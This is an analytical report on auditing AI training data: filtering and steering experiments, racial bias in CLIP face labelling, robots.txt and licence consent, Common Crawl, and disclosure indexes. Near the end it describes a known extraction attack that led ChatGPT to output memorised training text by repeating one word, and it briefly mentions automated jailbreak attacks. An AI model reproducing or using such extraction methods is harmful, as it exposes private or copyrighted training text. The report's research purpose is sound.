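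These studies mostly test filters one at a time, but developers apply several in a row. If three filters, working independently of one another, each kept 90% of one group's pages and 80% of another's, 73% of the first group's pages and 51% of the second's would remain. In practice, many of the same pages would probably fail all three filters, so the final gap would be smaller.

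## Training models on altered data to see what the contents do

An audit can show that a corpus contains hateful text, but not whether that text makes a model hateful. To find out, researchers train two or more models in the same way on data that differs in one respect, then compare their behavior. Unlike the LAION-400M regression, such an experiment can show that the data caused a difference. Each change to the data requires training another model, which takes a lot of computing, so most of these experiments use models with between one and two billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns.

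### Removing toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues ran the largest early set of such experiments in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 and The Pile that differed in the age of the data, the mix of sources, or the filters applied.

They scored every document's toxicity from 0 to 1 with Perspective, a program trained on online comments that people had rated, and removed documents above a cut-off. They tried five cut-offs, from a lenient 0.95 to a strict 0.3. They also tried C4's word blocklist and an inverse filter that removed the *least* toxic documents.

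They then gave each model prompts, many of them provocative, and used Perspective to score its output. To test whether the models could recognise toxic text, they trained each one a little further on labelled examples and measured its accuracy on four test sets. They also tested the models on general questions. The table shows the changes for C4, compared with a model trained on the unfiltered version.

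| Filter | Data kept | Producing toxic text | Recognising toxic text | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Cut-off 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Cut-off 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Cut-off 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Cut-off 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Cut-off 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Word blocklist | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% | |

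Filtering therefore involves a trade-off, though the gain is larger than the loss. The strictest filter halved the toxic output and lowered accuracy at recognizing toxic text by about 5% on average. Accuracy fell by only 1% to 2% on two of the test sets, but by 8% and 10% on two whose examples people had written to fool classifiers. Those larger losses would matter to a company that wants a model to moderate a forum.

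The blocklist reduced toxic output about as much as the 0.7 cut-off did, but it removed 21% of the data instead of 14%. It also discards many harmless pages about sexuality, so a classifier looks like the better tool, despite its own errors.

The smaller differences are unreliable, because Longpre and colleagues could train only one model on each version of the data. Their paper gives the model trained on unfiltered C4 a score of 91.2 on one recognition test in one table and 93.1 in another, a gap as large as most of the filters' effects. The direction of the effect is easier to believe, because recognition got worse with each stricter cut-off on both C4 and The Pile. Question answering may have got worse simply because a strict filter leaves less text to learn from. And because the researchers used Perspective both to filter the training data and to score the output, the fall in toxic output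 may be smaller for kinds of abuse that Perspective misses.

Longpre and colleagues filtered C4 for quality, using a classifier that favours text resembling Wikipedia and books. Removing the lowest-scoring 9% improved question answering by 2.5%, and even removing more than half the data left the model slightly better than with no filtering. But toxic output rose by 7% to 11% at all four filter strengths they tried.

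Books may partly explain why quality filtering raised toxic output. In The Pile they scored well for quality but had the most profanity and sexual content, and leaving them out cut toxic output by 6.2%. They can't be the whole explanation, because removing the *highest*-quality text from C4 also raised toxic output, by 9.7%. The comparison model, trained on unfiltered C4, may have produced unusually little toxic output. With the paper's other set of scores for unfiltered C4, the increases from quality filtering shrink to about 3–6%.

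### Adding toxic text, then correcting the model

After a model's main training, developers usually train it further to behave well before releasing it, so its toxicity before that step may matter less than how easily they can correct it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this with Olmo-1B, an open model of about one billion parameters. They kept about 20 billion tokens of C4 constant and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for its abusive content, in steps of 5% up to 25%. They trained two models on each mixture.

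As in the earlier experiments, more toxic text in the training data generally made the uncorrected models more toxic and better at recognising toxicity. Li and colleagues then tried several corrections. They added an instruction to the prompt to be respectful. They also tried steering, which finds the parts of the network whose activity best separates toxic from harmless text and pushes that activity in the harmless direction while the model writes. Finally, they tried further training on good examples, and on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives Perspective's toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for one of their two sets of prompts.

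| Correction | C4 only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

After every correction, the model trained partly on 4chan was less toxic than the one trained only on C4. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up about 10% of the training data. At higher shares, toxicity rose again but stayed below the level of the C4-only model.

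The strong steering that produced the score of 2.6 also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Its prediction error rose from 2.62 to 3.23 (lower is better). A fairer comparison is between models with similar prediction errors. Weak steering of the 4chan model gave a toxicity of 16.3 and an error of 2.65, both better than the 19.8 and 2.88 from strong steering of the C4-only model. But on the other set of prompts, the advantage nearly disappeared with heavier steering. The 4chan model scored 14.3 with an error of 2.85, and the C4-only model scored 13.3 with an error of 2.88.

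Li and colleagues explain their result by how networks store concepts. A network represents a concept roughly as a direction in a space of many dimensions. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement(*i*) = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all *j* ≠ *i*

Each *v* is a direction vector of length one, so entanglement is 0 if the concept's direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. In toy networks with 12 patterns and only four dimensions, a pattern that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest, and adding examples of it reduced its entanglement. So if toxicity is rare in the data, pushing a model away from it may also push the model away from unrelated things.

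The evidence from Olmo-1B fits this account but is modest. Simple classifiers that read the activity of the network's parts were better at spotting toxic text, by about one percentage point on average, when 25% of the model's training data came from 4chan. The improvement was concentrated among the better parts, though, and steering uses only the 30 best.

The results don't show that developers should stop filtering. Li and colleagues treated C4 as almost free of toxic text, but Mendu and colleagues classed 2.1% of its pages as toxic. The experiment therefore compared a little toxic text with a lot. It tested no addition smaller than 5%, so it doesn't show whether removing the last 2% makes a model harder to correct. Open models also carry a practical risk, since anyone who downloads one can run it without the steering and get more toxic output.

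Li and colleagues also ran automated attacks to make the models produce harmful answers. With strong steering, 46% of the attacks succeeded against the C4-only model and 38.5% against the model whose training data was 10% 4chan. They used only 200 prompts, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

### Removing a subject

Filtering looks much more effective when the aim is to keep a model from learning a subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text on areas of biology that someone could misuse. The models trained without that text did much worse on questions about those areas but no worse on unrelated tests. They also resisted long attempts to teach them the missing material. They could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt, so the researchers recommend combining filtering with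 other safeguards.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) offers a reason for the difference. It describes models trained on text with the medical tokens removed, then trained to refuse certain questions. They applied the refusals to new questions at least as well as an unfiltered model did. Such a model only has to tell familiar material from unfamiliar material. Toxicity is harder, because the words in an insult also appear in harmless sentences, and the model must learn what makes their use abusive.

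This explanation is plausible but incomplete. A model trained with whole medical documents removed was poor at applying refusals to new questions, even though it had also been trained on much less medical text. The filtering method may matter as much as the content it targets.

Removing a subject from image data may work less well. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) reports that a study found removing images of children gave only limited protection against the generation of abusive images.

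### Faces labelled as criminals

Most auditors can't afford to train a large image model many times, so some compare models that other people have released. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) compared 14 CLIP models trained on LAION-400M or LAION-2B-en. They showed each model 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database. The people in the portraits were paid volunteers who wore identical grey T-shirts and stated their own race and gender.

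Each model had to choose among eight labels: "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". If *c*ₖ is the match between the portrait and label *k*, the label's score is

exp(100*c*ₖ) / Σ exp(100*c*ⱼ)

where the sum covers all eight labels, so the scores add up to 1. The factor of 100 magnifies small differences. If one label matches a portrait better than another by just 0.01, its score is about 2.7 times as high.

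The largest type of model was 65% more likely to label Black men "criminal" when trained on LAION-2B-en than on LAION-400M, and 69% more likely to label Latino men that way. But the smaller types were 20% less likely to give Black men the label when trained on LAION-2B-en, and 47% less likely to give it to Latino men. In an earlier paper, Birhane and colleagues tested only the largest type and found that the average "criminal" score for Black men rose from 0.22 to 0.65. That score nearly tripled, so the later percentages must measure the change differently.

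The Mozilla Foundation (2024), where Birhane was an adviser, announced that larger training datasets make models more likely to classify people of colour as criminals. The results for the smaller models show that this is not always true.

The evidence is thinner than "14 models" suggests, even for the largest type. Two of the five types had no version trained on LAION-2B-en, so only three can be compared across datasets. Several of the 14 were also copies of one model saved at successive stages of training. The largest type had three files, two from successive stages of training on LAION-400M and one from training on LAION-2B-en. The main result therefore seems to rest on one training run for each dataset.

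Those runs differed in more than dataset size. As in the comparison of hateful captions, the larger dataset had a lower CLIP cut-off and perhaps different sources. Judging by the file names, the largest model trained on LAION-2B-en also processed about 32 billion pictures, counting repeats, compared with roughly 13 billion for its counterpart. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control the batch size or the number of passes through the data, and that different labels could reverse the results, but they still attribute the change to dataset size.

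The existing comparison used different training procedures as well as different datasets, so it does not isolate the effect of dataset size. Isolating it would require training one model on 400 million image-text pairs drawn at random from LAION-2B-en and another on the full set, with the same settings and the same number of images processed. Repeating both runs would show how much the scores vary by chance.

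Other comparisons of released CLIP models agree with the headline result but have the same weakness. Girrbach and colleagues describe one in which moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B doubled gender skew and greatly increased race skew. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, found that models trained on larger datasets associate faces with character traits in a more human-like way.

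The 2024 paper has stronger support for a simpler finding, that every model gave Black and Latino faces higher "criminal" scores than White and Asian faces, whichever dataset it was trained on. One of the smaller models trained on LAION-400M scored 66% for Black faces and 37% for White faces. The resemblance of plain frontal portraits to police photographs would not explain this gap, though it might raise the scores for everyone.

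### Leaving out sites that refuse AI crawlers

These experiments can also show what a developer loses by respecting website owners' wishes. Many sites now use robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, to exclude crawlers that collect AI training data. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed every FineWeb-Edu page whose site excluded such crawlers in January 2025, which cut the corpus by 8%. They call the resulting difference in a model's performance the "data compliance gap".

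Researchers trained one model of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of the full corpus and another on 100 billion tokens of the reduced corpus. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the first averaged 42.5% and the second 42.8%. They then also removed 1,158 news publishers, which made up another 4% of the text, and a third model trained on the remaining text averaged 42.6%.

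The lead of the model trained on the reduced corpus comes entirely from Winogrande, a test with two possible answers to each question, on which it scored 57.5% and the model trained on the full corpus scored 52.2%. Without that test, the full-corpus model would be ahead by 0.3 points, so the reduced corpus did not really produce a better model. Some of the tests were also too hard to reveal a loss. On one with five possible answers, all three models scored about 20%, the score expected from guessing. The safest reading is that any loss in general knowledge was too small for these tests to detect.

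Copying between websites helps explain why. Removing the *New York Times*'s own site did not remove all its articles, because other sites had republished them. The share of documents containing a run of 50 tokens from the newspaper fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%. However, the model trained on the reduced corpus was worse at handling facts from tables and lists, and at rejecting false statements written to deceive it.

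The loss in biomedicine appeared in a different experiment. Fan and colleagues took a model that had learned from 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without material from medical sites that refuse crawlers, such as WebMD and the publisher BioMed Central. Adding the medical sites raised the score on PubMedQA, a test based on research papers, from 61.4% to 63.0%, and the score on a set of questions about public health and science from 44.5% to 46.9%. When they instead added news sites, or mathematics and science sites, the PubMedQA score changed by only 0.2 points, so the medical gain is probably real, though small.

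The gap in PubMedQA scores may reflect the amount of medical text as much as its subject. The medical sites supplied about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion from the news sites and 1.4 billion from the mathematics and science sites. In an earlier version of the experiment, with a model that had been trained on only 90 billion tokens, adding the medical sites did not improve the PubMedQA score. The gap could widen if many more medical publishers refuse crawlers.

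### What small models can show about large ones

According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), the standard way for developers to choose training data is to train a small model on each candidate corpus and rank the corpora by the results. The usefulness of this method depends on how often the ranking holds for a larger model.

*DataDecide* (2025) tested whether small models can predict which training data will be better for larger ones. When it compared pairs of corpora from a set of 25, the corpus that was better for a model of 150 million parameters was also better for a model of one billion about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) also found that changes to the data mostly affect small and large models alike, except when the small model was about 370 times smaller than the large one.

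The learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each training step, also affects the results. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports more than 20,000 training runs. The correlation between small and large models' dataset rankings was below 0.75 with ordinary learning rates and above 0.92 with much lower ones. Researchers who experiment on a small model can therefore pick the wrong dataset because they used an ordinary learning rate.

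These studies mostly compare how well models perform, and good agreement on performance does not guarantee agreement on toxicity or bias. Some effects clearly depend on model size. In the face-labelling test, changing the dataset had opposite effects on larger and smaller models. Longpre and colleagues found that each year between the collection of the training text and the date of the test material lowered the scores of their 1.5-billion-parameter models by about 0.4 points on average, but made almost no difference to models with 20 million parameters.

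Tests on small models can also fail to detect a loss of knowledge because the models learned so little in the first place. With an AI model's help, Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about *New York Times* articles. Their model trained on the full corpus got 28.9% right and the one trained on permitted text got 27.5%, while guessing would give 25%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o got 89.8% without seeing the articles. A model that knows that much could lose far more when a source is removed, though it may also have learned the same facts from more sources.

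## Tracing where the data came from and whether its owners allowed it

Even a dataset with no abuse images or passwords can consist of material whose owners never agreed to its use. Some auditors therefore check which websites a dataset came from, what licences it carries and what rules those sites set for crawlers, rather than examining its content. The largest of these audits come from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers. Shayne Longpre, one of its leaders, also led the filtering experiments on C4 and The Pile.

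### Missing and wrong licences

A licence sets out what other people may do with a dataset, such as whether a company may use it in a product. The initiative began with more than 1,800 text datasets, which developers use mainly for fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw language model into something like a chatbot. MIT's *Data Provenance for AI*, a summary of the project, reports that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 68% of datasets and had an error rate above 50%. The error rate presumably covers only datasets with a listed licence, since the two figures add up to more than 100%. If so, fewer than one dataset in six showed the right licence.

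Licences often get lost when people repackage datasets. Someone merges several into a collection and uploads it without the original terms, and the next person copies the collection. The auditors had to trace each dataset through code repositories, websites and papers to its first release. They also found that the datasets closed to commercial use had more material in less common languages and covered a wider range of topics. A company that obeys the licences therefore loses language and topic coverage as well as data.

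### Permissive licences on restricted material

*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) extended the audit to 3,916 datasets released between 1990 and 2024. It recorded each dataset's licence and the terms of the websites or AI models that the material came from.

| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets with a non-commercial licence | 25% | 33% | 32% |
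| Content with a non-commercial licence | 21% | 26% | 33% |
| Content restricted by a source's terms | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |

According to the abstract, less than 33% of datasets have restrictive licences, but over 80% of the source content carries restrictions, though the figure for speech is a little lower. These figures can both be true because whoever releases a dataset chooses its licence, while the source of the content sets its own terms. If a university team downloads clips from YouTube, labels them and releases the result under a licence that allows commercial use, the dataset counts as permissively licensed. The content still counts as restricted, because YouTube's terms forbid outsiders to crawl the site and the team cannot waive them. This example is typical, since YouTube supplied 71% of the video and 69% of the speech in the audit.

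The 99.8% figure for text is presumably so high because a dataset counts as restricted in full if any one of its sources is. Encyclopedias, mainly Wikipedia, supplied over a trillion of the 2.1 trillion tokens, even though Wikipedia's licence allows commercial use. The restricted source is often a model from OpenAI or another company whose terms forbid using its output to build a competitor, which is narrower than a ban on commercial use. The text datasets were for fine-tuning, so the figure does not apply to raw web corpora such as C4.

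The researchers take no position on whether courts would enforce all these terms. But they found that the licence and the source's terms disagreed for 79% of the text, 55% of the speech and 65% of the video, so a developer who reads only the licence will often miss a restriction.

### What websites' rules allow

For web corpora, the most useful evidence of an owner's wishes is the site's robots.txt file, where the owner can ask all crawlers, or only named ones, to stay out of all or part of the site. Crawlers don't have to comply, but the major search engines and Common Crawl do.

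In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined the robots.txt files and terms of service of websites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They took the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text to each corpus, about 3,950 in all after overlaps, and 10,000 randomly chosen sites that appear in all three. For each site, they used monthly copies from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, covering January 2016 to April 2024. They called a site's text restricted if its robots.txt completely blocked any crawler on a list that included those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl.

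The share of text in the three corpora that came from restricted sites rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% by April 2024. Among the largest sources, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. News sites changed most, with the restricted share of their text rising from 3% to nearly 45%.

These numbers are higher than what any single developer would lose. In the sample of C4's largest sources, sites that shut out OpenAI supplied 25.9% of the text, sites that shut out Common Crawl supplied 13.3%, and sites that shut out Meta supplied 4.1%. C4 is built from Common Crawl's data, so someone rebuilding it from a new crawl would have lost about 13% of that text.

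The rise in restrictions also came after the corpora's makers had collected their pages. C4 dates from April 2019, and CommonPool draws on crawls from 2014 to 2022. OpenAI did not introduce its crawler, GPTBot, or explain how to block it until August 2023, according to Axios' *Major websites are blocking AI crawlers from accessing their content* (2023). Before then, site owners could block Common Crawl, or every crawler, but most had little reason to. A crawler reads robots.txt when it visits, so a snapshot that ends in 2022 contains pages from many sites that have since blocked crawlers. Longpre and colleagues do not claim that owners consented by not blocking crawlers earlier.

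They forecast that robots.txt would restrict another 2% to 4% of the text by April 2025. In January 2025, Fan and colleagues had to remove 8% of FineWeb-Edu to respect such refusals, and their small models performed almost as well without it. The 8% figure roughly fits the forecast, though it comes from a different corpus.

### When robots.txt and the terms of service disagree

Websites' terms of service restrict crawling much more than their robots.txt files do. By April 2024, about 45% of C4's text came from sites whose terms limited crawling. This estimate is rough because it relies on a small sample of sites and on software that classified their terms. The margin of error is about 15 percentage points for C4 and 30 for RefinedWeb.

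A site's terms and its robots.txt often conflict. The paper's detailed breakdown shows that 35.1% of the text came from sites whose terms forbade crawling but whose robots.txt did not restrict it. Another 20.3% came from sites with a restrictive robots.txt but no limits in their terms. Elsewhere the paper describes the same figures as shares of websites, with 35.1% having no robots.txt and 20.3% having no terms. That wording seems to be wrong, since the paper also shows that almost all of these large sites had a robots.txt by then. For 14.0 of the 20.3 points, robots.txt closed only part of the site, which need not contradict the terms. The larger group is the real problem, because a crawler that obeys robots.txt will collect text that the sites' terms forbid it to take.

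Some of the conflict comes from the design of robots.txt. Owners must name each crawler they want to refuse, and 4.5% of sites blocked two names that Anthropic says it does not use while leaving out its actual crawler. The format also has no standard way to allow a page for search or research but forbid it for commercial AI. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a replacement, describes robots.txt as a preference signal that people are using as a licensing system. It says that over a third of classified crawler requests come from mixed-purpose bots, so a site that blocks training may also drop out of search results. It also cites a 2025 Cloudflare report that the AI search company Perplexity had fetched pages from sites that blocked its declared crawler.

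Repeating this audit may become harder. Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026), by Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, describes how the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and others have begun to limit the archive's access to their sites, largely because they fear that AI companies take text from the archive. *Consent in Crisis* left out sites that it could not find there. A future audit that did the same would undercount refusals if the publishers most opposed to AI training also block the archive.

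### How many sites refuse now

Recent counts of websites that block AI crawlers range from under 1% to nearly 80%, mostly because they cover different sites. *How many news websites block AI crawlers* (Fletcher, 2024) and *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training bots* (Tobitt, 2026) covered leading news organisations. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared reputable news sites with ones that spread misinformation. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) covered 3.4 million ordinary sites in five countries, using domains recorded by Common Crawl.

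| Study | Sites | Date | Share refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fletcher | Top news sites, ten countries | End of 2023 | 48% (OpenAI only) |
| *Is Misinformation More Open?* | 3,369 reputable news sites | May 2025 | 60.0% |
| *Is Misinformation More Open?* | 710 misinformation sites | May 2025 | 9.1% |
| Tobitt | Almost 100 top British and American news sites | January 2026 | 79% |
| Lawenda | Czech sites | October 2026 | 3.82% |
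| Lawenda | German sites | October 2026 | 0.70% |

Refusal is still growing among large publishers. Press Gazette, where Tobitt works, found earlier that 61 of 106 top British and American news sites (58%) blocked an AI crawler in February 2024, though it may have checked a different set of crawlers. Reputable sites refuse more often than misinformation sites, which suggests that a corpus whose makers respect refusals will lose proportionally more good journalism than bad. Nobody has shown that this makes models less accurate, and the study does not claim it.

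Many of the refusals come from a web platform's default settings rather than a decision by the site owner. Lawenda compared each site's robots.txt with the templates that web platforms write for their customers. In the Czech Republic, 78% of the refusals came from such defaults, almost all from Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops. Archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops show that a line forbidding AI training appeared on 23 of them between mid-August and mid-September 2026. Without that line, only 0.84% of Czech sites would have refused. The update therefore seems to have more than quadrupled the Czech refusal rate in about a month.

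Few site owners block AI crawlers when they have to turn the block on themselves. Cloudflare offers its customers a ready-made robots.txt that blocks AI crawlers, but at most 2.1% of the sites it serves in any of the five countries use it. It is therefore hard to tell from a site's robots.txt whether the owner has consented to crawling or knowingly refused it. This matters legally in Europe, where anyone may mine content they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has opted out in machine-readable form. It is an open question whether a platform's default counts as the rights holder's choice.

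Lawenda also tested whether lists of sites taken from Common Crawl give an accurate refusal rate. In a random sample from the official register of Slovak domains, 4.30% of working sites refused, compared with 2.94% of those that were also on the Common Crawl list. The list therefore understated the refusal rate by about a third, because a site that blocks Common Crawl rarely gets onto it. This error probably affected *Consent in Crisis* less, because most of the blocking began after its corpora were complete. It will affect audits of newer corpora more, because those corpora leave out many refusing sites from the start.

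Robots.txt works even less well for pictures, because the original site's rules don't apply to copies on other sites. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from a standards body for the news industry, describes opt-outs that a photographer can store inside the image file, so that copies include them. None of these signals conveys the wishes of the people in the picture, or of those whose résumés and medical records appear on someone else's website.

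### What Common Crawl collects and why

The audits of C4 and its successors all trace the data to Common Crawl, whose founder had worried that Google's store of web data would let it dominate innovation. Common Crawl's staff still leave all cleaning to whoever uses the data, except for spam, which they told Baack they monitor and block by hand because a crawler can get stuck in a network of junk pages.

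The archive is also incomplete, despite its size. The crawler never copies a whole site, so even Wikipedia is only partly covered. About half of the addresses in each crawl had been fetched before. Because the crawler runs from the United States, a site with several languages may send it the English version. Common Crawl's director thought that a crawl ten times as large would mostly add lower-ranked pages and more junk. The crawls have become smaller. Common Crawl's *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.16 billion pages, compared with the three to five billion that Baack reported. It gives no reason for the drop, so the drop is not evidence that blocking has shrunk the archive.

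In 2023, the *Washington Post* ranked the websites that had supplied the most text to C4. Such rankings show readers which familiar names are in a corpus, but they make news look like a larger share of the text than it is. *Consent in Crisis* found that news sites made up, on average, half of the 2,000 largest sources in each of the three corpora, but supplied only about 11.5% of all the text in C4. Nearly half of C4's text came from the websites of organisations and individuals, most of them far too small to appear in a ranking.

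### Paywalled articles in the archive

In November 2025, *The Atlantic* reported that Common Crawl's archive held millions of paywalled articles. The magazine's explanation, quoted in Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'*, is that many news sites send the full article to every visitor, along with code that hides the text from non-subscribers. Common Crawl's crawler saves the page without running that code, so it keeps the whole article.

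The magazine also accused Common Crawl of misleading publishers who had asked it to delete their work. A search of its index for the *New York Times* returned "no captures" for every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained the newspaper's articles.

Common Crawl's director replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025). He denied lying to publishers and said that the crawler does not log in to sites or try to evade restrictions. He also said that the archive's files cannot be edited without breaking them. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves that publisher's pages out of later crawls and hides the old ones from its search tools.

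The two accounts agree on more than their tone suggests. The crawler can obtain paywalled text without trying to evade the paywall, because it never runs the page's programs. Skrenta also confirms that hiding a page from the index leaves it in the archive, which he calls standard practice, and says that nobody promised complete deletion. Even so, a publisher who searched the index and found nothing could reasonably have believed that its articles were gone. An auditor could make the same mistake, and has to open the archive files to find out what a crawl contains.

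Publishers have since put more pressure on Common Crawl. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that 20 of them, including CNN and NBC, had opted out by April 2026. In a June letter, a trade body for American digital publishers demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' protected work and delete what it had. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) quotes the trade body's lawyers, who argue that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime". By that argument, a publisher's failure to opt out does not count as permission. Skrenta did not comment on the letter.

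Common Crawl now keeps a public register of sites that have opted out, and one entry covers more than 900 news websites. In *Q2 2026 Update*, Skrenta (2026) says Common Crawl is also helping to develop a standard way for sites to express their preferences. Some critics doubt its neutrality because it has accepted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, though Skrenta says these are a small part of its funding and give donors no control. Even completely deleting the news articles from its archive would not remove them from C4, FineWeb or any other corpus already built from it.

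## What cannot be checked when the training data is closed or withdrawn

*The Atlantic* could challenge Common Crawl's account of its deletions because anyone can open the archive's files. Outsiders cannot check the training data of ChatGPT or Grok in the same way.

When a training dataset is closed, a parent cannot find out whether a child's picture is included, and an auditor cannot re-run the developer's filters. If the developer denies a complaint or promises to remove something, outsiders cannot verify the denial or the removal. Because LAION-5B was open, Human Rights Watch could find children's photographs in it, report them, and later confirm that the new version left them out.

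### How much developers disclose

Since 2023, a group of university researchers has scored AI companies on how much they publish about their main models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 points of information. Twelve concern how a company acquired its data, including its largest public datasets and its crawler's name. Five concern the data itself: its size, its mix of languages, its mix of subjects, whether any third party has direct access to it, and whether others could rebuild it from the description. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), gave a single score for data, based on different questions.

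| Company | Acquiring data, 2025 | Properties of the data, 2025 | Data, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% | |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% | |
| Google | 33% | 0% | 20% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% | 40% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% | |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% | |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 20% |
| Midjourney | 0% | 0% | |
| Mistral | 0% | 0% | |
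| xAI | 0% | 0% | |
| Average of all companies scored | 31% | 15% | 20% |

The most useful items for an auditor are third-party access and a description good enough to rebuild the data. Eleven of the 13 companies earned neither point, and only IBM earned both. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earned their only point for stating the data's size.

Three more points cover how a company processes its data, including filtering. Midjourney and Mistral earned no points on the 34 items about how they built their models. Anthropic earned three points, all on items about data acquisition, so it also got no credit for describing its filters.

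The average score across all topics rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 41 in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Part of the fall probably reflects a harder test, since the researchers kept only nine of the 100 items unchanged and made several others stricter. Companies also cooperated less, with only 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before.

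The 2023 and 2025 editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index show little sign of a trend in disclosure about training data. Six companies appear in both editions, and one of them, AI21 Labs, improved greatly. The other five averaged 16% on data in 2023 and 18% in 2025, when they earned 15 of a possible 85 points for data acquisition and data properties combined.

These scores measure what a company publishes, not whether it is accurate, so a developer could earn the point for language mix with figures that nobody outside the company has checked.

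Releasing a model for download doesn't make its training data available to check. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the account of the training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Some developers outside that group do provide one, including a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code.

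### Extracting memorised text

Outsiders can sometimes learn about closed training data from the finished model. In an extraction test, an auditor types the opening of a text and sees whether the model continues it word for word. A long match with a distinctive passage is strong evidence that the passage was in the training data. A model that had never seen the passage, but had a 50% chance of predicting each token, would get 50 in a row about once in a million billion attempts. A match with formulaic text is weaker evidence, because a model with a 95% chance of predicting each token would get all 50 about 8% of the time.

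In 2023, a team led by Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini got ChatGPT to output some of its training text by asking it to repeat one word endlessly. After many repetitions, it sometimes produced long passages from the web instead. To confirm that these were copies, the team searched for them in a collection of open corpora, including The Pile and Dolma. This method could not have confirmed a passage that appeared only in OpenAI's private sources.

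A match also doesn't show where the developer got the text. A model that reproduces a *New York Times* article may have learned it from a copy on another site.

Failing to extract a text from a model is very weak evidence that the text was absent from its training data. Models mostly memorise text that is repeated many times in the data, and developers train chatbots not to recite it. Extraction works worst for items such as a résumé that appears once in billions of documents. An ordinary auditor cannot use it to look for child abuse images, because a successful test would create an illegal image.

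### Testing whether an item was in the training data

A membership test looks for a weaker trace. A model usually predicts text slightly better if it trained on it, so the auditor measures the model's prediction error on a document and flags the document if the error is below some threshold. Let *t* be the share of included documents that the test flags, *f* the share of other documents that it flags wrongly, and *p* the share of all the tested documents that really were in the training data. The chance that a flagged document was included is then

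*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Michael Duan and colleagues tried several such tests in 2024 on the Pythia models. These models were trained on The Pile, so the researchers knew which documents were in the training data. In most settings the tests barely beat guessing. One reason is that large models are trained on most documents only about once, which leaves little trace. Another is that documents outside the training data often share phrases with documents inside it.

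Suppose a test this weak flags 55% of the documents that were in the training data and 45% of those that were not. If half of all the documents tested were in the training data, a flag would be right 55% of the time. If only one in 100 was, a flag would be right about 1% of the time. A stricter threshold might flag 5% of included documents and 1% of the rest. A flag would then be right 83% of the time if half the documents were included and 5% of the time if one in 100 was, but the test would miss 95% of the included documents.

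It is also hard to measure how often a test wrongly identifies a document as part of a closed model's training data, because this requires documents that were certainly not in that data. Articles published after the model's training meet this requirement, but they mention new names and events, which any older model predicts badly. The test may therefore look accurate only because it distinguishes new articles from old ones.

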